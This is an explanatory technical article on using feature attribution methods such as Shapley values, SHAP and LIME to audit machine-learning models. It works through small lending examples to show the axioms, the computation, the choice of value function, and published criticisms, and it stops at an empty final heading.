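# Feature Attribution as a Tool for Auditing Machine-Learning Models

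## What an audit asks and what a feature attribution answers

Feature attribution methods describe a machine-learning model's prediction in terms of its inputs. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. A lender, for instance, has records of earlier borrowers that show each borrower's income, postcode and missed payments, and whether the loan was good. A training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the recorded outcomes, called labels. The lender can then feed a new applicant's details into the trained model and get back a score. Each input variable is called a feature, such as income in this case, a pixel in an image model, or a word in a language model.

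Anyone can see what each feature does in a formula with three features, but many models in commercial use combine hundreds of features in ways that no reader could follow from the formula. Post hoc methods explain such models after training, without changing how they are trained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the standard notation. For a model *f* and an input *x* with *d* features, an attribution is a list of *d* numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, which divide the credit or blame for the prediction *f*(*x*) among the features.

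The numbers mean something only in comparison with a baseline, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) that stands for the ordinary case. Many methods have the property of completeness, which means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′),

where *x*′ is the baseline. Suppose an applicant scores 640 and the baseline applicant 600. The attributions must then sum to 40, perhaps +55 for income, −25 for missed payments and +10 for postcode. Against a baseline applicant who scores 700, the same prediction leaves −60 to divide, and the individual scores change accordingly.

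The best-known way to divide the difference is the Shapley value, a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. SHAP, a widely used method, computes or approximates this value. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complicated model's outputs near one input and takes the scores from the simple model.

All of this is local, meaning it concerns one prediction. Global methods describe the model over a whole dataset, often by averaging the size of many local scores. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper on financial regulation (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), notes that customers mostly want local explanations of their own cases, while developers, validators and regulators care more about how the model behaves overall. An auditor may need both, since a model can use a feature heavily for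 a small group of people and hardly at all on average.

### Four questions behind one chart

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against preset criteria. The auditor may be a company's employee, an outside contractor, or a third party the company did not hire, such as a regulator or journalist. Many audits do not involve features. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that mainly compares selection rates or scores across sexes and ethnic groups, which can be done with a table of outcomes. Attributions become relevant when the auditor wants to know which inputs influenced the outcomes.

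Suppose an auditor of a lending model computes attributions and finds a large score for postcode. She might want to draw at least four conclusions from it, and they are easy to confuse.

An auditor may ask whether a model's output depends on postcode. It does if two inputs that differ only in postcode get different outputs, so finding one such pair proves dependence. Independence is much harder to establish from outside, because the auditor would have to try every combination of the other features, and thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system in general unless the auditor adds assumptions. Sometimes independence is easy to establish from the model's internals. For example, the output of a decision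 tree that never splits on postcode cannot depend on it.

A finding about dependence applies only to the particular model that the auditor tested. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, may use postcode differently, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) warns that two auditors can reach opposite conclusions for that reason alone.

An auditor might ask what would happen to an applicant if her postcode changed. On a narrow reading, the auditor edits that one input and queries the model again. On a wider reading, the applicant moves house, and her rent, commute and perhaps income change too. The model's output after a real move therefore depends on how the features influence one another in the world, which the auditor cannot learn by querying the model. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effects for this reason. They write that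 most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors seldom state and which seldom hold.

Even on the narrow reading, an attribution gives the answer only indirectly. A score of −25 for missed payments is that feature's share of the distance from the baseline, not the number of missed payments at which the lender would have said yes. To find that number, the auditor needs a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change in the input that would reverse the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000.

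**How much predictive information does postcode carry?** The answer depends on the data, not on any trained model. It also depends on whether postcode is considered alone or alongside other features. Postcode may predict repayment well on its own yet add nothing once the lender knows income. A good model can then ignore postcode, in which case postcode's attribution will be zero or close to it. *Null importance* (2026) treats this as a reason why importance methods disagree: a feature can be relevant to the subject under study and still get a low score because other features duplicate its information, so two methods with different results may be measuring different things.

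People often mistake a model's feature scores for facts about the world. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) reports SHAP importances for four models of the same Boston dataset. The importances differed meaningfully from model to model, although the relationships in the data were the same. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) states that a positive weight of this kind implies only that the feature is useful to that model.

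*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of reliance on a feature. "Model reliance" is how much one fixed model relies on the feature. "Model class reliance" is the range of reliance across all models of a given type that predict about equally well. "Algorithm reliance" compares what a training algorithm achieves with and without the feature. An auditor who wants to know what a lender would lose by giving up postcode needs algorithm reliance, and an attribution computed from the existing model is a poor substitute.

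**Is something wrong with the training data?** Labels may be wrong. The data may contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but has no meaningful link to the task, such as a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. There may also be leakage, meaning that the training inputs contain information about the answer that would not be available in use. For example, a model can predict loan default very accurately from the number of calls a lender's collections department has made to a borrower, because staff make those calls only after the borrower has stopped paying.

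In such cases, a high attribution for an odd feature is a good lead, but only a lead until somebody opens the records and finds out how the column was filled. Attributions that look normal do not show that the data is sound, since randomly scattered wrong labels need not raise the score of any particular feature. Cen and Alur stress that the same training data can produce many models, which differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness depending on the rest of the training process, so a fault in the data does not show that the deployed model has inherited it.

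### What the auditor needs to be given

Work on these questions often uses two kinds of test, ablation and retraining. Ablation means removing, replacing or shuffling a feature in a trained model's inputs without changing the model. Retraining means fitting a new model to data that no longer contain the feature. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes a simple form of ablation, in which the analyst shuffles one variable's values among the cases and compares the model's error before and after. This requires some labelled cases and the ability to run the model. Retraining requires much more access, which many auditors never get.

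Casper and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind a final choice. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including weights and gradients (the rates at which the output changes with tiny changes in an input). Separate from these levels is outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor with full white-box access may therefore still be unable to examine the training data.

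| Question about feature *j* | What the answer describes | What the auditor needs | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on *j*? | One trained model | Queries to show dependence; often the weights to rule it out | Vary *j* and hold the other inputs fixed |
| What would happen to this case if *j* changed? | One trained model at one input, and for a real change also the world | Queries; for a real change, causal knowledge as well | Edit the input and query again |
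| How much predictive information does *j* carry? | The data | Labelled data and the means to retrain | Fit models with and without *j* |
| Is something wrong with the training data? | The training set | The training data and a record of their origin | Inspect the records |

Among attribution methods, Shapley values and LIME need only queries to the model, although an auditor who computes Shapley values against a population also needs a sample of that population. Methods that use gradients need white-box access, or at least a developer who will run the calculation and share the result. Casper and colleagues call an arrangement of this second kind "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis she likes on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

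Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Queries provide evidence about the system that the company will release, whereas the training data, training procedure or architecture alone is compatible with many different systems. Queries also expose fewer trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same procedure after the developer changes the architecture. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is too little. They note that black-box explanation methods can work only by altering inputs and observing the outputs, that the results are frequently misleading, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

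The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also accept that queries are not always sufficient. Whether queries are enough for feature attribution depends a good deal on the model. A credit model with twenty tabular inputs takes so little computation to run that an auditor can query it hundreds of thousands of times and learn a lot about it. For a large neural network with many thousands of inputs, using gradients saves substantial computation. Better access to either model will not answer a question about the training data.

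### A lender with two features

A very small example makes it possible to compare the methods on the same numbers. A lender knows two things about each applicant. Income, X₁, is 1 if high and 0 if low. Postcode, X₂, is 1 for one district and 0 for another. Each takes the value 1 with probability one half, and the two agree 90% of the time:

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 0** | 45% | 5% |
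| **X₁ = 1** | 5% | 45% |

The true repayment score is Y = 10·X₁, so income determines it exactly. The two models to audit are F, which outputs 10·X₁, and G, which outputs 10·X₂. The applicant has a high income (X₁ = 1) and lives in the first district (X₂ = 1), so both models give her a score of 10.

### Who uses attributions today

The best recent figures come from finance, and they more often cover explanation methods in general than attribution in particular. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), half of 340 financial institutions said they use explainability methods, for which the report gives SHAP and LIME as examples, and 79% of regulators rated explainability and interpretability as important or critical to their objectives. The first figure is doubtful, because the report's conclusion puts adoption at fewer than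 a quarter of firms. Firms also seem to lack expertise, since 52% of AI vendors in the survey rated their financial clients' expertise in these methods as low or absent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), as cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, found that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used methods among the UK firms surveyed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, under which an insurer's use of a complex model could be conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, notes their growing use in regulated fields and warns that inaccurate attributions can do harm when people use them to contest a refusal or audit for fairness. Supervisors are also starting to build their own tools. *Project Noor*,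 a joint effort by the BIS, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, aims to produce a prototype that supervisors could use to examine a bank's model independently, though the bank would remain responsible for explaining it.

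## Computing Shapley attributions and what their axioms guarantee

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how people might divide what they gain together. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* (2009 reprint). A game here is a set of players and a function *v* that gives the worth of every coalition, or group of players.

When the method is applied to a model, the players are the features. A coalition *S* is a set of features whose values are known, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the analyst has to fill in the rest, using a rule called the value function. Marginal filling-in, the simpler of two common rules, draws values for the missing features from the population without regard to the known ones.

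### The formula

Suppose the features become known one at a time. The output starts at the baseline output, when nothing is known, and moves with each arrival until it reaches the prediction. The Shapley value of feature *j* is the average movement at the moment *j* arrives, over all *d*! possible orders:

φⱼ = (1/*d*!) Σ_π [ *v*(*P* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*P*) ],

where π runs over the orders and *P* is the set of features that come before *j* in π. Every order counts equally.

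The movement depends only on which features came before *j*, and not on their sequence, so many orders give the same number. Grouping them gives the subset form:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *S* runs over all coalitions without *j*. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* precede *j*. The earlier features can come in |*S*|! sequences and the later ones in (*d* − |*S*| − 1)!. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, write the same weight as 1/*d* divided by the number of coalitions of that size, which shows that each size of coalition has the same total influence. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-feature coalitions 1/6, and the pair 1/3. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result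 as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. "At random" here means drawing the size first and then the members.

Take model F, which outputs 10·X₁, and the applicant with a high income in the first district. Half the population has a high income, so marginal filling-in gives four coalition outputs:

| Known features | Inputs to F | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both drawn from the population | 5 |
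| Income | Income = 1, postcode drawn | 10 |
| Postcode | Income drawn, postcode = 1 | 5 |
| Both | Income = 1, postcode = 1 | 10 |

Adding income raises the output from 5 to 10 whether it is added before or after postcode, and adding postcode never changes the output. Income therefore gets 5 and postcode gets 0, which sum to the difference between the prediction of 10 and the baseline output of 5. For model G, which uses only postcode, postcode gets 5 and income gets 0.

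### The four axioms

Many other rules could divide those five points. The usual argument for Shapley's rule is that it alone satisfies four axioms.

Completeness means that the scores sum to *v*(all features) − *v*(none), so an auditor can account for the whole difference. Large positive and negative scores can cancel, so a small difference does not mean that every feature had a small effect.

Under symmetry, two features must get the same score if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The order and names of the features therefore cannot affect the result.

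The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that adds nothing to any coalition. With marginal filling-in, a feature that the model ignores is always a dummy, so an exact score other than zero proves that the model's output depends on the feature. A feature that the model uses can also score zero, because it may raise the output in some coalitions and lower it in others, and these effects can average to zero. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a score of zero for postcode that the model ignores postcode.

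Linearity requires that the scores for the sum of two value functions equal the sum of the scores for each. If a lender's model averages 200 decision trees, the auditor can compute attributions for each tree and average them. Linearity does not cover nonlinear transformations, so an auditor who has attributions for a model's log-odds cannot convert them into attributions for the probability and has to compute those separately.

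The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's own list of axioms, which has only three because one of them implies both completeness and the dummy property.

### Why only one allocation satisfies them

The proof starts with simple games in which the axioms determine every attribution. Each game is defined by a set of features *R* and has value 1 when every feature in *R* is known and 0 otherwise. Features outside *R* are dummies, so they get zero. Features inside *R* are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and completeness makes each share 1/|*R*|.

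Any value function, once the analyst subtracts the baseline output, is a weighted sum of such games, and there is only one way to choose the weights. The weight *c* of a single feature is its effect when it is the only one known. A pair's weight is what the two features add together beyond their separate effects, and so on for larger sets. Linearity then leaves no freedom:

φⱼ = Σ *c*(*R*)/|*R*|, summed over all sets *R* that contain *j*.

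In other words, Shapley's rule divides every joint effect equally among the features that produce it.

Without linearity, rules other than the Shapley value satisfy the remaining axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes one that assigns zero to dummy features and splits the total equally among the rest. For the applicant with scores of +55, −25 and +10, it would assign 13⅓ to each feature, which is useless to an auditor. Yet linearity has the weakest intuitive support of the axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook in which it is described as "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

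Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that the Shapley value can be derived without the linearity axiom. He kept symmetry and completeness and replaced the other two axioms with a monotonicity condition, which requires that a player's share be at least as large in one game as in another if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, use a version of this condition that they call consistency. For an auditor comparing two versions of a model, consistency guarantees that the score of a feature such as income will not fall if the feature adds at least as much to every coalition in the new version as in the old. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive attribution method whose scores differ from Shapley values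 must violate completeness or consistency.

The axioms also don't have to apply to as many games as Shapley assumed. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that they determine the value uniquely even when applied only to games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game under study. An auditor can therefore accept the axioms for one model and one applicant without taking a view on unrelated games.

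### Computing the scores

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every coalition of features. A model with d features has 2ᵈ coalitions, or about a million when d is 20. Each output is an average over background rows, which are sample cases that supply the values of absent features.

No efficient method is known for computing exact Shapley values for models in general. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) points out that the problem is #P-complete for weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, and an efficient algorithm for one of them would imply P = NP. A credit scorecard that adds up points and approves everyone above a cutoff has the same structure as a voting game, so even a very simple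 model can be hard to explain exactly. Fast methods exist when the weights are small whole numbers.

Shapley values are easy to compute for some kinds of model. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score as *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − E[*X*ⱼ]), the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For F, the income score is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5, as before.

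TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, computes Shapley attributions for decision trees and tree ensembles. To find a coalition's output, it works down the tree, taking the applicant's branch at a split on a known feature. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The algorithm tracks all the coalitions together in one pass through the tree, so its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth instead of doubling with each feature. For an ensemble, the linearity axiom allows it to add up the results from each tree. An interventional version uses background rows and corresponds to marginal filling-in. The two versions can give different scores when features are correlated, so an auditor should record which one the software ran.

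For other models, the auditor has to estimate. The most direct way is to sample orderings:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random background row.
2. Run the model on the background row.
3. Replace the row's values with the applicant's, one feature at a time in the chosen order, and run the model after each replacement.
4. Credit each feature with the change in output when its value went in.
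5. Repeat, and average the credits for each feature.

One pass takes *d* + 1 queries and yields one marginal contribution for each feature. If a feature's contributions have standard deviation *s*, the standard error of their average after *m* passes is *s*/√*m*, so halving the standard error takes four times as many queries.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the same problem into a regression. It represents each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a known feature and 0 for an absent one, and fits a linear formula φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φ_d*z*_d to the coalition outputs by least squares. A coalition of size *k* gets the weight

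(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, *k*) · *k* · (*d* − *k*) ],

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three features have weight 1/4 and pairs have weight 1/8. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they come closest to showing one feature's effect alone or its effect when everything else is known. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the formula must match the baseline output and the prediction exactly.

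Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all coalitions included, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. For F, the two infinite weights force φ₀ = 5 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 5. The coalitions {income} and {postcode} each have weight 1/2, so the regression minimises ½(φ₁ − 5)² + ½φ₂², which is smallest at φ₁ = 5 and φ₂ = 0. LIME fits a similar regression with weights chosen by rule of thumb, so it does not generally recover the Shapley values. With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling each feature's score separately.

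Newer estimators mostly keep one of these two schemes but choose their queries more carefully. Many pair each ordering with its reverse, or each coalition with its complement. With a fixed baseline, one ordering and its reverse give exact Shapley values for any model whose features interact only in pairs, because each feature in a pair follows the other in exactly one of the two orderings. Other estimators fit a fast substitute model, such as a small tree ensemble, to the sampled coalition outputs. They compute the substitute's Shapley values exactly and use sampling only to estimate those of the difference between the real outputs and the substitute's. By linearity, the Shapley values of the substitute and of the difference add up to those of the original model, and the sampling error falls if the substitute is close.

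### Checking that an estimate has converged

An auditor cannot test the accuracy of estimated scores by checking whether they add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. KernelSHAP forces the scores to have that sum however few coalitions it uses, and in the sampling procedure above, the credits in every pass add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the background row's.

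A better check is the standard error of each score. Suppose postcode's estimated score is +10 and its contributions vary between passes with a standard deviation of 20. After 100 passes, the standard error is 2 and the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 14. After 1,600 passes, the interval runs from about 9 to 11. How much precision the auditor needs depends on how she will use the score. If she wants to report that postcode outranks another feature, she needs the interval for the difference between their scores. She should also repeat the calculation with a new random seed and test the software on a model whose correct scores are known, such as F.

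The background rows are a separate source of error. With 100 rows drawn at random, the baseline output of F has a standard error of 0.5, which carries over to income's score. If the auditor keeps those rows and samples more orderings, the estimate converges to the correct score for those 100 rows, which may differ from the score for the population. She has to redraw the rows to see how much the score varies with the rows drawn.

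Estimates can be poor even for small models. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) trained decision trees on six public datasets with yes-or-no features and compared the SHAP software's feature rankings with those from exact Shapley values. The rankings matched in 113 of 3,200 cases, or 3.5%. In about 70% of cases, at most eight pairs of features were in the wrong order. Requiring identical rankings is a strict test, since a tiny error can swap two features with nearly equal scores. But an auditor with ten such features has no reason to estimate, because ten features form only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to enumerate.

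### Objections to the axioms

Computing Shapley scores precisely is of little use if their axioms don't suit feature importance, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether they do. In their setting, *v*(*S*) measures how well the features in *S* alone predict the outcome. They ask why an importance measure's behavior on these submodels should matter, since most of them predict badly. They also doubt that importance should be additive, especially when features interact.

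Both objections also apply to a single prediction, though with less force. A lender always knows both income and postcode, so *v*({postcode}) describes a situation that never occurs in its business. An auditor could avoid such coalitions by comparing only the full input with the input minus one feature. But the resulting scores would generally not sum to the prediction's distance from the baseline output, and if either of two features was enough for approval, each would get zero. Avoiding these problems requires the partial coalitions. The objection to making scores add up is weaker here because that distance is a definite quantity to divide, but dividing joint effects equally is still a convention. Dubey, Neyman and Weber, in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, regard completeness as natural for fair division but drop it when the aim is to describe the prospects of different roles in a game.

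Verdinelli and Wasserman propose other axioms. One requires a score of zero if and only if the outcome's expected value does not depend on the feature, which would close the gap left by the dummy axiom. Another requires that correlation among the features not affect the scores. Shapley values do not satisfy either axiom in general, but the measures that do have other problems, including extra estimation bias, and Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that no measure is perfect.

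Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values fit badly with what people want from an explanation. One of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Every coalition except the full one has output zero, so each feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one input is a thousand times larger than another. Equal shares are defensible because the product needs every factor, but an auditor cannot use them to identify which input was unusual.

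They also note that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. A Shapley attribution explains why the prediction differs from an average, and that average may not match any real case. In Model F, for example, the baseline output is 5, but every applicant scores either 0 or 10.

Even the sign of a score can mislead someone who wants a better result. Kumar and colleagues take the model *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², with *x* drawn from a standard normal distribution. For someone at *x* = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so *x* gets an attribution of +2. Any change in *x* would lower her output, because 2 is the maximum, but the positive score might lead her to think that raising *x* would help.

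The evidence on how people use the scores is mixed. Lundberg and Lee report user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than several rival methods did. Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. They also cite an experiment by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These results are compatible, because an explanation can look sensible without helping people catch errors. For an audit, helping people catch errors matters more.

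### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva make the more serious charge that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

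One of their examples can be restated as a lending rule. The lender approves employed applicants if their income is high, and approves unemployed applicants if they have a guarantor. All eight combinations are equally common, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. An employed applicant with a low income and a guarantor is refused. Her job and low income are enough to ensure refusal, so the guarantor is irrelevant. Yet the guarantor scores +1/8, against −1/4 for employment and −3/8 for income. The guarantor's score is positive because, in coalitions where employment is unknown, half of the filled-in applicants are unemployed and would be approved with a guarantor.

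A relevant feature can also receive a score of zero. If the same applicant had a high income, the lender would approve her, and employment would be relevant because a job and a high income together guarantee approval. But employment would still score zero, because it raises the output by 1/4 when only income is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only the guarantor is known, and these effects cancel.

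Létoffé and colleagues give an even smaller case, with two yes-or-no features and a numerical output. If feature 1 equals 1, the output is always 1. If feature 1 equals 0, the output is 3/2 when feature 2 equals 1 and −1/2 when it equals 0. When both features equal 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, yet it scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. Feature 1 scores 0 because learning it first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, learning it after feature 2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and these two changes cancel.

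Other papers extend the result. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) present a four-feature decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, some Boolean functions have Shapley values that rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the failures to models whose output cannot change abruptly. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't establish how often such cases arise in the models that lenders or hospitals train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to later research.

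*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, and answers that a score of zero for a crucial feature will mislead people whatever it technically means. It adds that early researchers promised more than this defence allows, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

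Both sides are partly right. The examples do not break the dummy axiom, because the guarantor is not a dummy: it changes the lending rule's output for unemployed applicants. An auditor can correctly conclude from the +1/8 that the model uses guarantors somewhere. But she would misinform the refused applicant by saying that the guarantor counted in the applicant's favour, since the application would also have been refused without one. That claim treats an average over partly unknown applicants as a statement about this applicant.

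The critics have since traced the fault to the value function and kept Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a value function should have, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses one that has them. Its *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features in *S* are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, the refused applicant's employment and income each get 1/2 in the lending rule, and the guarantor gets 0. In the two-feature case, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For model F, income gets 1 and postcode gets 0.

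Unlike Shapley values, these repaired scores are never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and they sum to 1 instead of to a number of points. For a numerical output, the analyst must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* states that the repaired scores are at least as hard to compute as the originals, which Huang and Marques-Silva had expected in 2023. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for a class of logical circuits on which ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. Computing a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features would also determine whether a feature is relevant.

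Access is another obstacle, because proving that a set of features is sufficient, or that an output does not depend on a feature, usually requires the model's internals. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a version that uses a sample of the model's inputs and outputs, but it can show only that the sample contains no counterexample.

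## Deciding what it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley's formula divides up the worth of coalitions, but it does not define a model's output when some inputs are missing. A prediction therefore has no Shapley values until somebody chooses a value function and a baseline. The earlier scores for model F, 5 for income and 0 for postcode, came from marginal filling-in. Another common rule gives the same applicant 3 for income and 2 for postcode.

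*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that, because of this freedom, the uniqueness theorem is no reason to trust one set of scores over another. The theorem holds separately for each value function, so an auditor can satisfy all four axioms and still get different scores by choosing a different value function.

### Three value functions

Write *x* for the applicant, *S* for the set of known features and *R* for the rest. The single-reference value function takes the missing values from one fixed baseline applicant *x*′:

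*v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*_S, *x*′_R).

The marginal value function draws them from the population, whatever the known values are:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_R)].

This is the average of the single-reference value over baseline applicants drawn at random. The conditional value function averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values:

*v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S].

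The marginal and conditional versions are the same when the features are independent. Income and postcode agree for 90% of the lender's applicants, so the two versions differ here.

With a single baseline, the scores can depend heavily on which baseline the auditor chooses, because any feature on which the applicant and the baseline agree gets a score of zero. Suppose the auditor compares the applicant, who has a high income and lives in the first district, with a low-income applicant from the same district. Under F, income gets 10 and postcode gets 0. Under G, which uses only postcode, both features get 0 because the two applicants have the same postcode and therefore the same output. An auditor who tries only one baseline can thus miss the only feature a model uses.

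Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining why it refused a loan could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on features she cannot change, such as age, so that the scores cover only features she can change. When no single baseline stands out, they suggest averaging the scores over many baselines.

An analyst who draws missing values from the population still has to choose whether to take them all from one real person's record or draw each value separately. Suppose a model outputs 10 if income and postcode are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its baseline output is 4.5 with whole records and 2.5 with separate draws, so the scores add up to a different total.

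### Model F with conditional filling-in

| Known features | People in the average | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All applicants | 5 |
| Income | Applicants with a high income | 10 |
| Postcode | Applicants in the first district | 9 |
| Both | High-income applicants in the first district | 10 |

Only the third row differs from the marginal calculation. Nine in ten people in the first district have a high income, and F gives each of them 10 and everyone else 0, so the average is 9. If income is known first, it raises the output from 5 to 10 and postcode adds nothing. If postcode is known first, it raises the output from 5 to 9 and income adds 1. Income's average contribution is therefore (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and postcode's is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

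F never uses postcode, yet postcode gets two of the five points. The dummy axiom still holds, because it requires a zero score only for features that never change the value function *v*, and learning the postcode does change *v*. If the two features agree for a share *p* of applicants, postcode's score is (10*p* − 5)/2. The score is zero when the features are independent and 2.5 when they always agree. F and G then receive identical scores, 2.5 for each feature, although they are different functions.

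### The case for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through nearly the same example and conclude that conditional filling-in is the wrong way to drop a feature. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income and postcode may influence each other, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the model's output, and an analyst can change one without affecting the others. The effect of setting one input is therefore found by averaging the model's output over the other inputs as they normally occur, which gives the marginal value function.

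Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then approximated these with marginal ones because the conditional ones were hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition mistaken, and they wrote partly to stop others from changing the software to match the definition.

Their experiments are less informative than their argument. They tested linear models, defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and found larger errors with conditional values than with marginal ones. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so they had already assumed that marginal values were correct. The experiments do show that the two kinds of value can differ substantially on real data, in this case smartphone measurements of human activity.

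Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model was linear and ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional filling-in gave non-zero scores to those seven. In an audit that checks whether a lender has left out a forbidden feature, such scores could lead to a false accusation.

Conditional scores can also have the wrong sign. In another of their examples, restated here for a lender, a high income adds 100 points to the model's output and a savings account adds 1. A third of applicants have both, a third have only the high income, and a third have only the account. For a high-income applicant, the account feature scores about +16 if they have no account and about −8 if they have one, even though having an account raises the output. This happens because everyone without an account has a high income, so learning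 that an applicant has no account raises the expected output.

The average output for people who share a feature value is also hard to estimate. If nobody else has exactly the applicant's income, that average is just her own prediction. If all her values are unique, whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole difference from the baseline, and because each feature comes first equally often, they all get the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging over people with similar values, but the scores changed with the definition of "similar". Other analysts assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a normal distribution, and the scores then depend on that assumption.

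### Outputs for people who do not exist

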